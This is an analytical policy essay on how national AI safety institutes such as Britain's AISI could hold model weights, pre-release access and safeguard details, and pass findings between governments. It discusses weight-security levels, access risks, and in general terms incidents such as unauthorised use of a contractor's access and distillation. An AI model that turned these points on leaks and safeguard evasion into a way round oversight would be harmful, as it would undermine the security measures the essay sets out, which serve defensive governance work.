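# National AI safety bodies as custodians of sensitive AI technology and intermediaries between governments

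## The bodies, the partnerships and the problem of trust

National AI safety bodies are public organisations that test advanced AI systems and advise their governments on the risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and many large economies now have one or something similar. Few can regulate anyone, but their technical staff can test how good a model (the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT) is at breaking into computers, for example, or how easily a user can talk it out of its safety rules. This work requires early access to models and produces findings that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The bodies are therefore a natural choice for governments that want to share advanced AI with one another and need someone to guard it and vouch for its use, though it is less clear that they can do that job.

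In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, not to give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) their new models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

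The United States is the supplier state here, with legal power over the company that makes the technology. It had something to gain from British testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and an American agency that relies on those models benefits whenever the developer fixes one. But once a model or a list of its weaknesses is in London, the US government cannot see who reads it, what else British agencies do with it, or whether someone steals it. The official did not accuse Britain of carelessness, and the stated reason concerned only the order of testing. The wider American worry in 2026 was misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*,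 2026), and a leak through a friendly government would help those users as much as a leak from the developer.

Britain, the receiving state, has the opposite problem. It cannot see whether a model is as safe as the developer and the American government claim, and early testing is its main way of finding out. It also cannot be sure that the supply will last. *Import Imperatives*, Leicht's essay on why middle powers should import frontier AI, lists the risks to the importer in rising order of severity: the supplier raises prices, then throttles supply, then cuts it off altogether. Leicht considers a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporter's credibility, but the American order of June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models makes it seem less unlikely than that phrase suggests. One of Leicht's remedies is for the importer to run sensitive applications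 in its own high-security data centres. That would reduce the importer's exposure but increase the supplier's, because the model would then be on foreign soil.

### What counts as sensitive

"Sensitive AI technology" covers several things that leak in different ways and do different amounts of damage when they do.

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines and train the safety behaviour out of it, and nobody can recall the copy.
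- Pre-release access is permission to test a model before its developer makes it available to customers. Often the tester only sends queries over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, so the developer can end the arrangement at any time. What the tester has learned by then, it keeps.
- Details of safeguards include how a developer's filters recognise a request for help with a weapon. A good description of a filter is most of the way to a method for evading it.
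- Unpatched vulnerabilities are flaws that nobody has yet repaired, either in ordinary software, where a capable model may have found them, or in the model's own defences. They lose most of their value to an attacker once the fix is out, so the danger lies in the interval.
- Test questions on weapons measure whether a model could help someone make, for instance, a biological agent. Specialists write them around the steps that amateurs get wrong, which makes the question set a partial guide to those steps. If the questions find their way into a model's training data they also stop working as a test.

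An evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, usually involves more than one of these. How many depends on the depth of the test. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access, where the tester can also inspect the model's internals. It also distinguishes access to the model before and after the fine-tuning that shapes its behaviour. Thorough evaluations may need the more intrusive kinds of access. These would make a safety body's judgement most useful to a foreign government, but a supplier state also has most reason to refuse them.

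A single body may act as both a custodian and an intermediary. A custodian holds something sensitive for others, under limits on its use, copying and onward transfer. An intermediary passes access, findings or assurances between parties that do not fully trust one another. If AISI tells a foreign ministry that a model's safeguards held up under attack, it is acting as an intermediary and offering an attestation, a statement that something is true, made to people who cannot see the evidence. Verification is more demanding than attestation because it means establishing whether a party keeps a specific commitment, using evidence that the party cannot freely choose or fake.

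### The bodies

The organisations that might take on these roles differ a good deal in what they can demand and in what they can afford.

| Body | Parent | Legal powers over developers | Size | Tests models before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year (2026) | Yes, if developers agree |
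| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department of Commerce, through its standards institute, NIST | Works through voluntary agreements | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) | Yes, if developers agree |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and impose sanctions | Over 125 staff (2025) | Has legal rights of access, but does not license releases |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Joins shared tests of released models |
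| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | A few dozen staff (2025) | Joins shared tests of released models |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | A state electronics research institute, under the science ministry | None | About 30 staff planned (2024) | Joins shared tests of released models |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with Nanyang Technological University | None | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | Leads and joins shared tests of released models |
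| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None | A hub with partner universities | Mainly research and tools |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | No single ministry; a network of institutes and universities | None | Member institutions supply the staff | Members test released models |

Only the British figures are for 2026. The others are older, some are founding budgets, and several of these bodies have probably grown since. Even so, the gap between the AI Security Institute (AISI) and most of the others is wide enough that a partner government wanting an independent view of an unreleased model would have few other places to go. The British figures come from AISI's own account of itself, which also lists priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the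 world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

AISI's money, however, does not give it any right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it cannot compel companies to share anything and relies on their goodwill, and September's episode showed that a company's goodwill is not enough when its own government objects. The EU AI Office is the exception in the table. Its legal powers make it less dependent on goodwill, but they also complicate cooperation. The OECD-hosted essay lists differences in legal mandate among the obstacles to sharing findings. A developer will be less willing to show AISI a weakness voluntarily if the finding might reach an office that can punish the developer.

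Chinese institutes and universities presented China's association in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the foreign bodies, but it is a different sort of organisation, one that jointly represents institutions that were already doing the research. A foreign government could exchange methods with it, but its assurances about what Chinese companies or ministries do with a model would carry less weight because it has no authority over either.

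The other bodies are not neutral either. AISI is a directorate of a British ministry, with strong links to the prime minister's office. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In November 2026, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the head of government in their public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. This closeness helps a foreign partner because AISI can get a warning heard at the top of government, but it also means Washington has to assume that the British state can know what AISI knows.

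### From Bletchley to the renamings

Governments set up these bodies to understand AI without relying entirely on AI companies, not to guard technology for one another. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum on joint work. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes plans to share methods, exchange staff, share information on the capabilities and risks of models, and carry out at least one joint test. The two sides planned to run that test on a publicly accessible model, which avoided most of the custody problem.

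The international network came out of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists its first members as the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Neither China nor India was among them. The members' experts first met in San Francisco that November. The founding statement referred to advancing the science of AI safety and listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and developing evaluations together, but set no goals or mechanism. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name suits a group that compares methods,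 and the founding terms don't oblige a member to hand over a model or let another member inspect its premises.

CSIS had higher hopes for the institutes themselves, suggesting that they could become arbiters like the American road safety agency, whose crash tests and star ratings let buyers trust cars they cannot examine. But the road safety agency buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot prepare a special one. A safety institute that tests an unreleased model examines whatever the developer provides, for as long as the developer allows.

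By then both founding governments were changing the purpose of their institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its brief was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

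These changes probably made both bodies better suited to holding secrets, since security work brings them closer to agencies that do so routinely. They also tied each body more openly to its own country's interests, which is undesirable in an intermediary. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) still argues for institutes as "trusted nodes" in an international network, and proposes common standards for reporting incidents, shared evaluation methods and regional groupings. These measures would help institutes understand one another's results, but they would not let a supplier state see what a partner had recently done with a model.

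### What a technology partnership contains

Governments mostly arrange the sharing of AI through wider agreements in which a safety body plays a small part. A bilateral technology partnership typically covers compute (the computing power to train and run models), access to models or help in selling them, joint research, and common standards. The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, signed on 18 September 2025 during President Trump's state visit, includes all of these in some form. Leicht calls it perhaps the closest thing so far to the kind of import agreement middle powers need.

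The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, which gives the full text, also covers nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two sides intend to run joint research programmes in areas such as medicine and fusion, allocate time on each other's public research computers, and promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The last AI topic listed is the safety bodies, CAISI and AISI, which are to work towards best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards, improve understanding of the most capable models, and exchange staff.

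The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) described this as strengthening and refocusing the partnership between the two bodies. Compared with the 2024 memorandum, the deal shows more evidence of refocusing than of strengthening. The memorandum promised a joint test, but the deal does not. The deal also gives AISI no right to see any model and sets no rules for how either side should store what it receives or limit its use. The closest it comes is a paragraph on research security, in which the governments acknowledge each other's "mature approaches" and agree to share good practice, in effect declaring each other's protections adequate.

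The deal is also a weak commitment. It creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and either government can leave by giving notice. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal while pressing for concessions on food safety rules and on trade in farm and industrial goods, as the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that Britain would first have to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

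Talks on the deal had restarted by February 2026 but have not got far. In May a member of parliament asked what progress the government had made in setting up the ministerial working group that the memorandum provides for. The minister's reply in June, in the UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentioned continuing discussions with Washington on the deal's joint initiatives but not the working group. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, judged in late October that the revival was only partial. The two sides still disagreed about Britain's tax on large digital companies and its online safety rules, and investors had abandoned some of the pledges they made alongside the deal.

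None of these disputes concerned AISI's ability to keep secrets. A safety body with perfect security and an excellent record with developers could still have its partnership put on hold over a dispute about beef or taxes. The damage was limited, because the memorandum leaves existing agreements between the governments untouched and the institutes' own 2024 arrangement did not depend on it. Other channels also stayed open. In September 2026, the day before news broke of the White House's request about AISI, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the British and American defence ministries were setting up their own partnership on AI and autonomous systems, between a Ministry of Defence taskforce and the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The two governments were deepening cooperation on military AI in the same week that the American government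 was trying to delay British access to commercial models, so general trust between allies does not determine who may see a particular model, or when.

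## What it means for a public body to hold sensitive AI technology

If general trust between allies does not decide who may see a model, a supplier state needs narrower promises from the body that receives it. Custody consists of five such promises to whoever hands over the model: to keep it secure, use it only for the agreed purpose, pass it to nobody else without permission, report any loss, and return or delete it when the agreement ends.

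Companies that let outsiders test their AI models can already require the security controls listed in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Before granting access, a company can assess the tester's security and screen its staff. It can limit access to one evaluation task, look for queries that do not fit that task, and make testers work in an environment from which they cannot export anything. The contract can require the tester to report any breach and to destroy the data at the end, and the company can set credentials to expire automatically.

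The supplier can check some of the custodian's conduct more easily than the rest. It can see in its own logs what a tester asked the model, and it can end access by expiring a password, even if the tester is dishonest. But without inspecting the custodian, the supplier cannot tell whether a copy survives on another machine, and nobody can erase what a researcher remembers. A tester's purpose is just as hard to judge from outside, because a query that measures whether a model can break into a power company's network looks much the same as a query from someone who wants to break into one.

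Unlike an owner, a custodian must ask before selling, destroying or repurposing what it holds. Its role is also close to the opposite of a regulator's, because it accepts rules from a company, or from the state behind it, rather than enforcing rules on the company.

Escrow is a closer comparison. In escrow, a neutral party holds an asset until some condition is met, as when a software supplier deposits its source code so that customers can have it if the supplier goes bankrupt. An importing country might want the same arrangement for model weights, so that it would receive them if the supplier state cut off access. But the importing country's own safety body would make a poor escrow agent, because its government would benefit from the release.

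### What could leak, and what would stop it

The things a safety body might hold call for very different amounts of custody. Hurel and colleagues offer a way to compare them, which they call the Access–Risk Matrix. In three workshops in late 2025, engineers, testers and security specialists helped them rate eight kinds of access against eight risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, "medium" that the access clearly helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These four kinds of access and four risks matter most for a safety body:

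| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlives its permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Reading weights and other internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing weights and other internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |

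The ratings are expert judgements supported by few public incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix covers access only by testing companies and independent researchers, not by government regulators or law enforcement, so applying it to AISI goes somewhat beyond its scope.

The matrix rates the ability to change a model's internals as the highest risk, and queries and evaluation results as the lowest. That rating seems too low for evaluation results held by a government body. A private tester with one client knows only that company's weaknesses. According to the RUSI report, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its files on them would be worth more to a thief than any single set of results.

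**Access over the developer's interface** involves the least custody. The tester holds a password and transcripts, while the model stays with the developer. The clearest risk is that outsiders gain access through the tester's account. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The transcripts are also sensitive, because someone with enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models through ordinary customer access. The developer provides most of the protection through hardware security keys, query limits, monitoring, and the ability to switch the account off.

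**Access with safeguards removed** uses the same connection but is more dangerous. Testers want it because they learn little about how much information a model could provide on nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Anyone who steals this password gets a model that will help with almost anything, and the transcripts may themselves contain usable instructions for a weapon. Caps and monitoring still work, but the custodian also has to vet the people who run the tests, keep their output on isolated machines, and set a rule for when to destroy it. If the developer also lets testers retrain the model, they can change its internals, so the developer should keep the altered copy on its own computers.

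Details of safeguards are harder to protect than their small size suggests. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and information about their safeguards, which the institute used to look for ways around them. Once somebody has read a description of a safeguard, the developer cannot take it back. A later RAND report makes a similar point about the know-how behind AI models. Weights can be kept on a few secured servers, but know-how also exists in documents, messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Need-to-know rules help, as does prompt reporting of leaks, because the developer can then change the safeguard and make the leaked description out of date.

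**Weights on government machines** require all five duties in full. The developer can no longer see how the model is used or end access to it, and a leak is permanent. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. AISI's account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI does not mention a transfer of weights. Neither does NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), which announced that the American institute would have access to the two companies' major new models before and after release. Custody of weights is therefore mostly a question for the future, which could arise, for example, if a government wanted to run a foreign model on its own secure computers.

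### How secure the weights would have to be

Anyone negotiating over model weights needs a way to specify how well the weights must be protected. The usual vocabulary comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should defeat, and listed the minimum measures a system would need at each level.

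| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, a commercial data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
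| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels include protection against disloyal staff only from SL3 up. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2, so a government body that borrowed a company's model weights and secured them to SL2 would rely heavily on its employees' honesty.

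The levels are less exact than one might expect of a numbered scale. RAND presents them as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but increasingly disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. An agreement that required only that weights be held at SL4 would therefore leave much open to dispute.

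In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. A non-profit task force with members from the main AI companies has since tried to work out the details. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It would put the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only code that the organisation has tested and signed could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if every other defence failed. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, and at an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about three months to leave the building.

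Developers themselves are some way short of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates, since companies don't publish their security levels.

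Giving a government body a copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft, even if the body is at SL4 and more secure than the developer. The weights would be safer if they moved to that body, but in practice the developer would keep its copy, and a thief could steal either one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer's copy has a 10 per cent chance of theft in a given year and the government's has an independent 5 per cent chance. The chance that someone steals at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 per cent, so the second copy raises the risk by almost half. RAND makes the general point that good security around one copy does not help if a weaker copy exists elsewhere. A second copy therefore needs its own justification, such as tests that nobody can run on the developer's premises.

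### The British programme on secure infrastructure

Britain is trying to improve the technology a public body would need to hold model weights. In January 2026, the government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint research programme between the science department, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer systems. The threats it lists are theft of models, compromise of the data they process, tampering or disruption, and harmful actions by AI agents running inside the system. The government invited companies and universities to comment by the end of February and said it would use their responses to plan technical pilots.

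Several of the programme's eight research areas are directly relevant to a custodian's duties. One is digital rights management for models, which uses technical controls to make weights hard to copy and to confirm that a machine is running the approved version. Another is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it, so that the machine's operator cannot simply read the weights out of memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, though in 2024 the technology was not ready for production. The programme may also study ways to produce evidence that hardware, software and weights are all in their approved state, controlled gateways between more and less trusted systems, and monitoring of the fast links between AI chips, through which an intruder could move weights unnoticed. The other areas are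 advanced cryptography, better records of what an AI system is doing, and defences against people who extract a model's secrets by sending it queries.

If this research succeeds, it will help a custodian keep weights secure and show that it has not copied them. It will do less to ensure that the custodian uses them only for the agreed purpose, since a locked-down machine can still run approved weights on the wrong task. The programme's stated aim is also wider than custody for foreign partners. The government wants Britain to be a trusted place to develop and deploy advanced AI, which mostly means commercial data centres. AISI's role in the programme is evidence of its expertise, but the government has not said that AISI itself will store anyone's weights.

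### Why a public body

A private testing company or a university could also take on the five duties. The case for preferring a public body has four premises, each partly true: it has no AI product to sell, it can put its staff through government security clearance, it is accountable in law, and it is likely to outlast a start-up.

A body without a product will not use a developer's secrets to build a competing model, but its government may be a customer or promoter of the same developer. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes the British government's deal with OpenAI and its science department's memorandum with Anthropic, both meant to improve public services. The same department housed AISI, so it was responsible for both a partnership with Anthropic and a team looking for faults in Anthropic's models. In the United States, the Pentagon offered contracts worth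 $200 million to several leading companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to the government for as little as $1. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were proposing safety measures to help them keep their federal contracts.

A government has a conflict of interest when it tests models from companies it also partners with or buys from, though this threatens the testing body's findings more than its custody of sensitive material. A ministry that has just announced a partnership with a company has a reason to want a mild report on that company's model, but no obvious reason to want the model's weights stolen. The narrower risk to custody is that officials negotiating a purchase could benefit from knowing the hidden flaws in the product or in a rival's. Keeping the testers' files away from the buyers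 would address most of that risk. Private testing has a more direct version of the same conflict, because a testing company often depends on the developer for access and sometimes for income.

Security clearance is probably the best argument for a public custodian, because a government body can use government clearance itself. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for company staff, with interviews of referees and close monitoring at the top. They describe this as the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private organisation can manage, but leave open whether it is good enough against a hostile state.

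Security clearance does not address the movement of staff between safety bodies and laboratories. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. People who took a pay cut to join can reverse it by leaving, and their most likely employers are the companies whose models they have been testing. An evaluator who knows how one company's filters work and then joins its competitor has broken no clearance rule, because clearance is mainly concerned with foreign powers, blackmail and carelessness. The draft SL5 standard deals with this by restricting what people may do after they leave. AISI could adopt those restrictions, and could also keep a recruit away from a former employer's models for a time. Both measures have drawbacks because few people can do this work, and a body that already pays less will find it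 harder to hire if it also limits where its staff can go next. Private testers recruit from the same pool and have weaker sanctions against someone who discloses confidential information.

The premise about legal accountability depends on whom the body is accountable to. A British public body answers to ministers, Parliament and the courts, none of which has a duty to protect an American company's secrets or an American government's interests. This accountability also lets ministers direct the body. Accountability weakens when the rules are secret, because a legislature can't easily hold an agency to rules it has not seen. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it. Tucker found members of Congress complaining that the administration's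 approach was ad hoc.

Private custodians also seem to be subject to political direction. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, and the company complied by suspending access for all its customers. A private tester in London or Washington would also have to obey a lawful order. Although a government has good reasons to keep test results secret, it seems to have much weaker reasons to hide the rules on who may see them, how long the body keeps them and what counts as a permitted use. A law could set those rules and require any minister who wants an exception to put the instruction in writing and tell the supplier. No such law currently governs AISI, so its legal accountability is weaker than the term suggests.

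The work continued through the renamings and new missions of 2025, although those changes make continuity look like the weakest premise. In its account of collaborating with Anthropic and OpenAI, written after both changes, AISI describes joint work with CAISI and thanks the companies for deep access. This suggests that the technical relationships were more stable than the politics around them. For custody, the obligation has to survive a change of government. A contract can provide for that by binding any successor to the body that signed it and by giving the supplier the right to demand deletion if the successor's mission changes. The same difficulty arises when a private company fails or is bought, usually with less warning.

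On balance, the argument favours public bodies for holding the most sensitive material, where the likely thief is a foreign state and vetting matters most. The case for them is much weaker for ordinary access through an interface, where the developer keeps most of the control and a private tester with good security can do the job about as well.

### Access by consent and access by law

AISI works with developers' consent, whereas the EU AI Office can act without it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the Office demand information and documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. Developers can read these powers in advance and dispute them in court. The American order of June 2026 on early government access, by contrast, is nominally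 voluntary and applies to models above a classified threshold.

RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. This makes sense from a company's point of view, since a custodian promises to use what it receives for one purpose, while a regulator that finds evidence of a violation is supposed to act on it, whatever the purpose of the original request.

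This difference affects what each body sees. AISI has received internal tools and safeguard details that no law required anyone to hand over. The AI Office can insist on an answer, but people who answer a formal demand tend to supply little beyond what it covers. It is also unclear how much the office can insist on. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories should give independent outside testers sufficient access, time and resources, but Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on what "sufficient" means.

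AISI's access depends on developers' consent, so a developer that suspects it of misusing material can stop cooperating. That risk gives AISI a strong reason to handle material properly, but also a reason to be careful about how harshly it reports on the developer. The AI Office is less exposed to this pressure, but a supplier state is likely to find it a more worrying custodian, since European law could require an American company to hand over material that the US government would rather keep in the country.

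Britain may have to choose between these models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. If ministers gave AISI the power to compel and punish companies, it would no longer depend on their goodwill, but they would probably volunteer less. A separate regulator could hold those powers while AISI kept its advisory role, but developers would want to know what AISI was allowed to tell the regulator, so the duty against onward transfer would also arise between two offices of the same government.

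### When the intelligence service asks

Suppose AISI has access to an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, to measure how well the model finds flaws in software. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, asks AISI to run the model on software that a hostile state's armed forces use, and to hand over any flaws it finds. The request might be lawful and, from a British point of view, a good idea.

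The definition of custody does not allow AISI to agree to GCHQ's request, because the developer gave access for safety testing and GCHQ is asking for a different use followed by a transfer to a third party. How clear this is depends on the wording of the agreement. The American agreements of 2024 provided for research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks, which would not cover GCHQ's request. If the agreement had said "national security purposes", it would cover the request, and AISI could agree without breaching it.

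Even when AISI holds a model for a narrow purpose, it is difficult to limit how its findings are used. To test a model's hacking ability properly, AISI may have to let it look for flaws in real software, and the model may find some that nobody knew about. Telling the software's maker fits the purpose of the test, and so does telling the NCSC, which helps British organisations defend themselves. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which could use the same flaw for attack. A flat ban on sharing with intelligence agencies would not work, because the NCSC is AISI's partner in the programme on protecting model weights. The rule therefore has to cover how people use a finding as well as who receives it, and use is much harder for an outsider to check.

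AISI's directors might decline a request from another agency, but AISI is part of a ministry, and a minister could turn the request into an instruction. A voluntary agreement with a foreign company would offer little protection against that. Fear of losing developers' goodwill would be a stronger deterrent, provided the developer was likely to find out. It might find out if AISI was working through the developer's interface, because several thousand queries about one country's military software would stand out in the logs. If the weights were on a British government machine, the developer would have no logs to check, and the deterrent would mostly disappear.

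GCHQ does not need to use AISI's access to a model in breach of a testing agreement, even in an emergency. If an attack on British hospitals were days away and the model could help to stop it, sticking to the agreement's terms would look absurd, but GCHQ could ask the developer directly. With its own government's approval, the developer could say yes within hours if the case was good, and AISI would have broken no promise. The testing agreement could name the people to call. GCHQ would need to go through AISI only if the developer would refuse, and the purpose would then be to get round that refusal. A developer worried about this should keep the weights on its own machines and exclude intelligence use in the agreement by name.

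## Standing between two governments and a developer

A safety body can be an excellent custodian without disclosing anything, but to help two governments share AI, it has to pass something between them. What it passes determines how much each government must trust it. People who want safety institutes to "cooperate" may mean any of four roles.

A messenger passes on information without adding its own judgement, so no one has to trust its ability to test models. Suppose an American developer discovers that its new model can break into software that Australian hospitals use, and AISI passes the warning to the Australian government. AISI needs permission from the developer, and probably from the American government, with a clear limit on who may read the warning. It also needs the Australian government to provide a secure channel and promise to respect that limit.

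A joint tester examines a model alongside a counterpart from the other country. The supplier state has to tolerate a foreign team working on the model, and the developer has to give both teams similar access. The receiving state has to provide qualified staff. Both sides have to reveal some of their methods, including test questions they would rather keep private. In return, each can watch how the other gets its results, so neither has to rely much on trust.

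A certifier tests a model alone, and the other government accepts the result without repeating the tests. European and American drug regulators similarly rely on each other's factory inspections. This saves the most effort but requires a lot of trust. The certifier needs enough access to reach a firm conclusion, an agreed standard for what counts as a pass, and a partner who believes it would report bad news about its own country's companies. For the certificate to be more than an opinion, the partner must also treat it as settling a question, such as whether a hospital may use the model.

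A broker works between rivals that distrust each other too much to deal directly. Each rival must believe that the broker is not working for the other, and each must give it something useful, such as access to a model or an honest account of an accident. Allies can correct a messenger's mistake through other channels, but the United States and China have few such channels for AI.

AISI already carries messages and takes part in joint testing. No government has promised to accept its results as certification, and the case for using it as a broker rests mostly on what it might do in future.

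### What the agreements promise

Three of AISI's bilateral agreements show how far governments have been willing to go. The British and American institutes signed theirs in April 2024. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a memorandum between AISI and the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which ministers met to sign in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers the renewal, on 13 October, of a partnership that dates from May 2024. This is what the governments' announcements of the three agreements contain:

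| | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Capabilities and risks of models | Frontier capabilities and research findings | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
| Testing | At least one joint test, on a publicly accessible model | Joint work on best practice | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations |
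| Staff exchanges | "Exploring" | Possible | "Exploring" |
| Standards | A common approach to testing | International best practice | Interoperable standards for AI security |
| Access to unreleased models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Accepting each other's test results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

These agreements bind the parties only loosely. By British convention, a memorandum of understanding records what governments intend and creates no obligation in international law. The announcement of the Canadian renewal does not mention legal force, deadlines or penalties. The most specific promise in the table, the joint test of 2024, is also the oldest, and it too was a statement of intent. Both 2026 agreements are vaguer about testing, although the institutes had much more experience of it by then.

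The Canadian renewal goes furthest on secrecy. Intelligence allies such as the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) normally must ask the originator of a secret before passing it on. This is the same as the custodian's duty against onward transfer, and allies have practised it for decades, so a warning that a model could help someone make a weapon would be fairly safe in such a channel. But intelligence agencies run the channel, and a developer may have shared its model on the condition that those agencies would not use the findings.

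Canada and Britain also come closest to certification, since they want common standards that allow "recognition" of good security practices. If that works, a Canadian department might one day accept that a data centre is secure because it meets a British standard. Accepting a British judgement that a model is safe would be a much bigger step.

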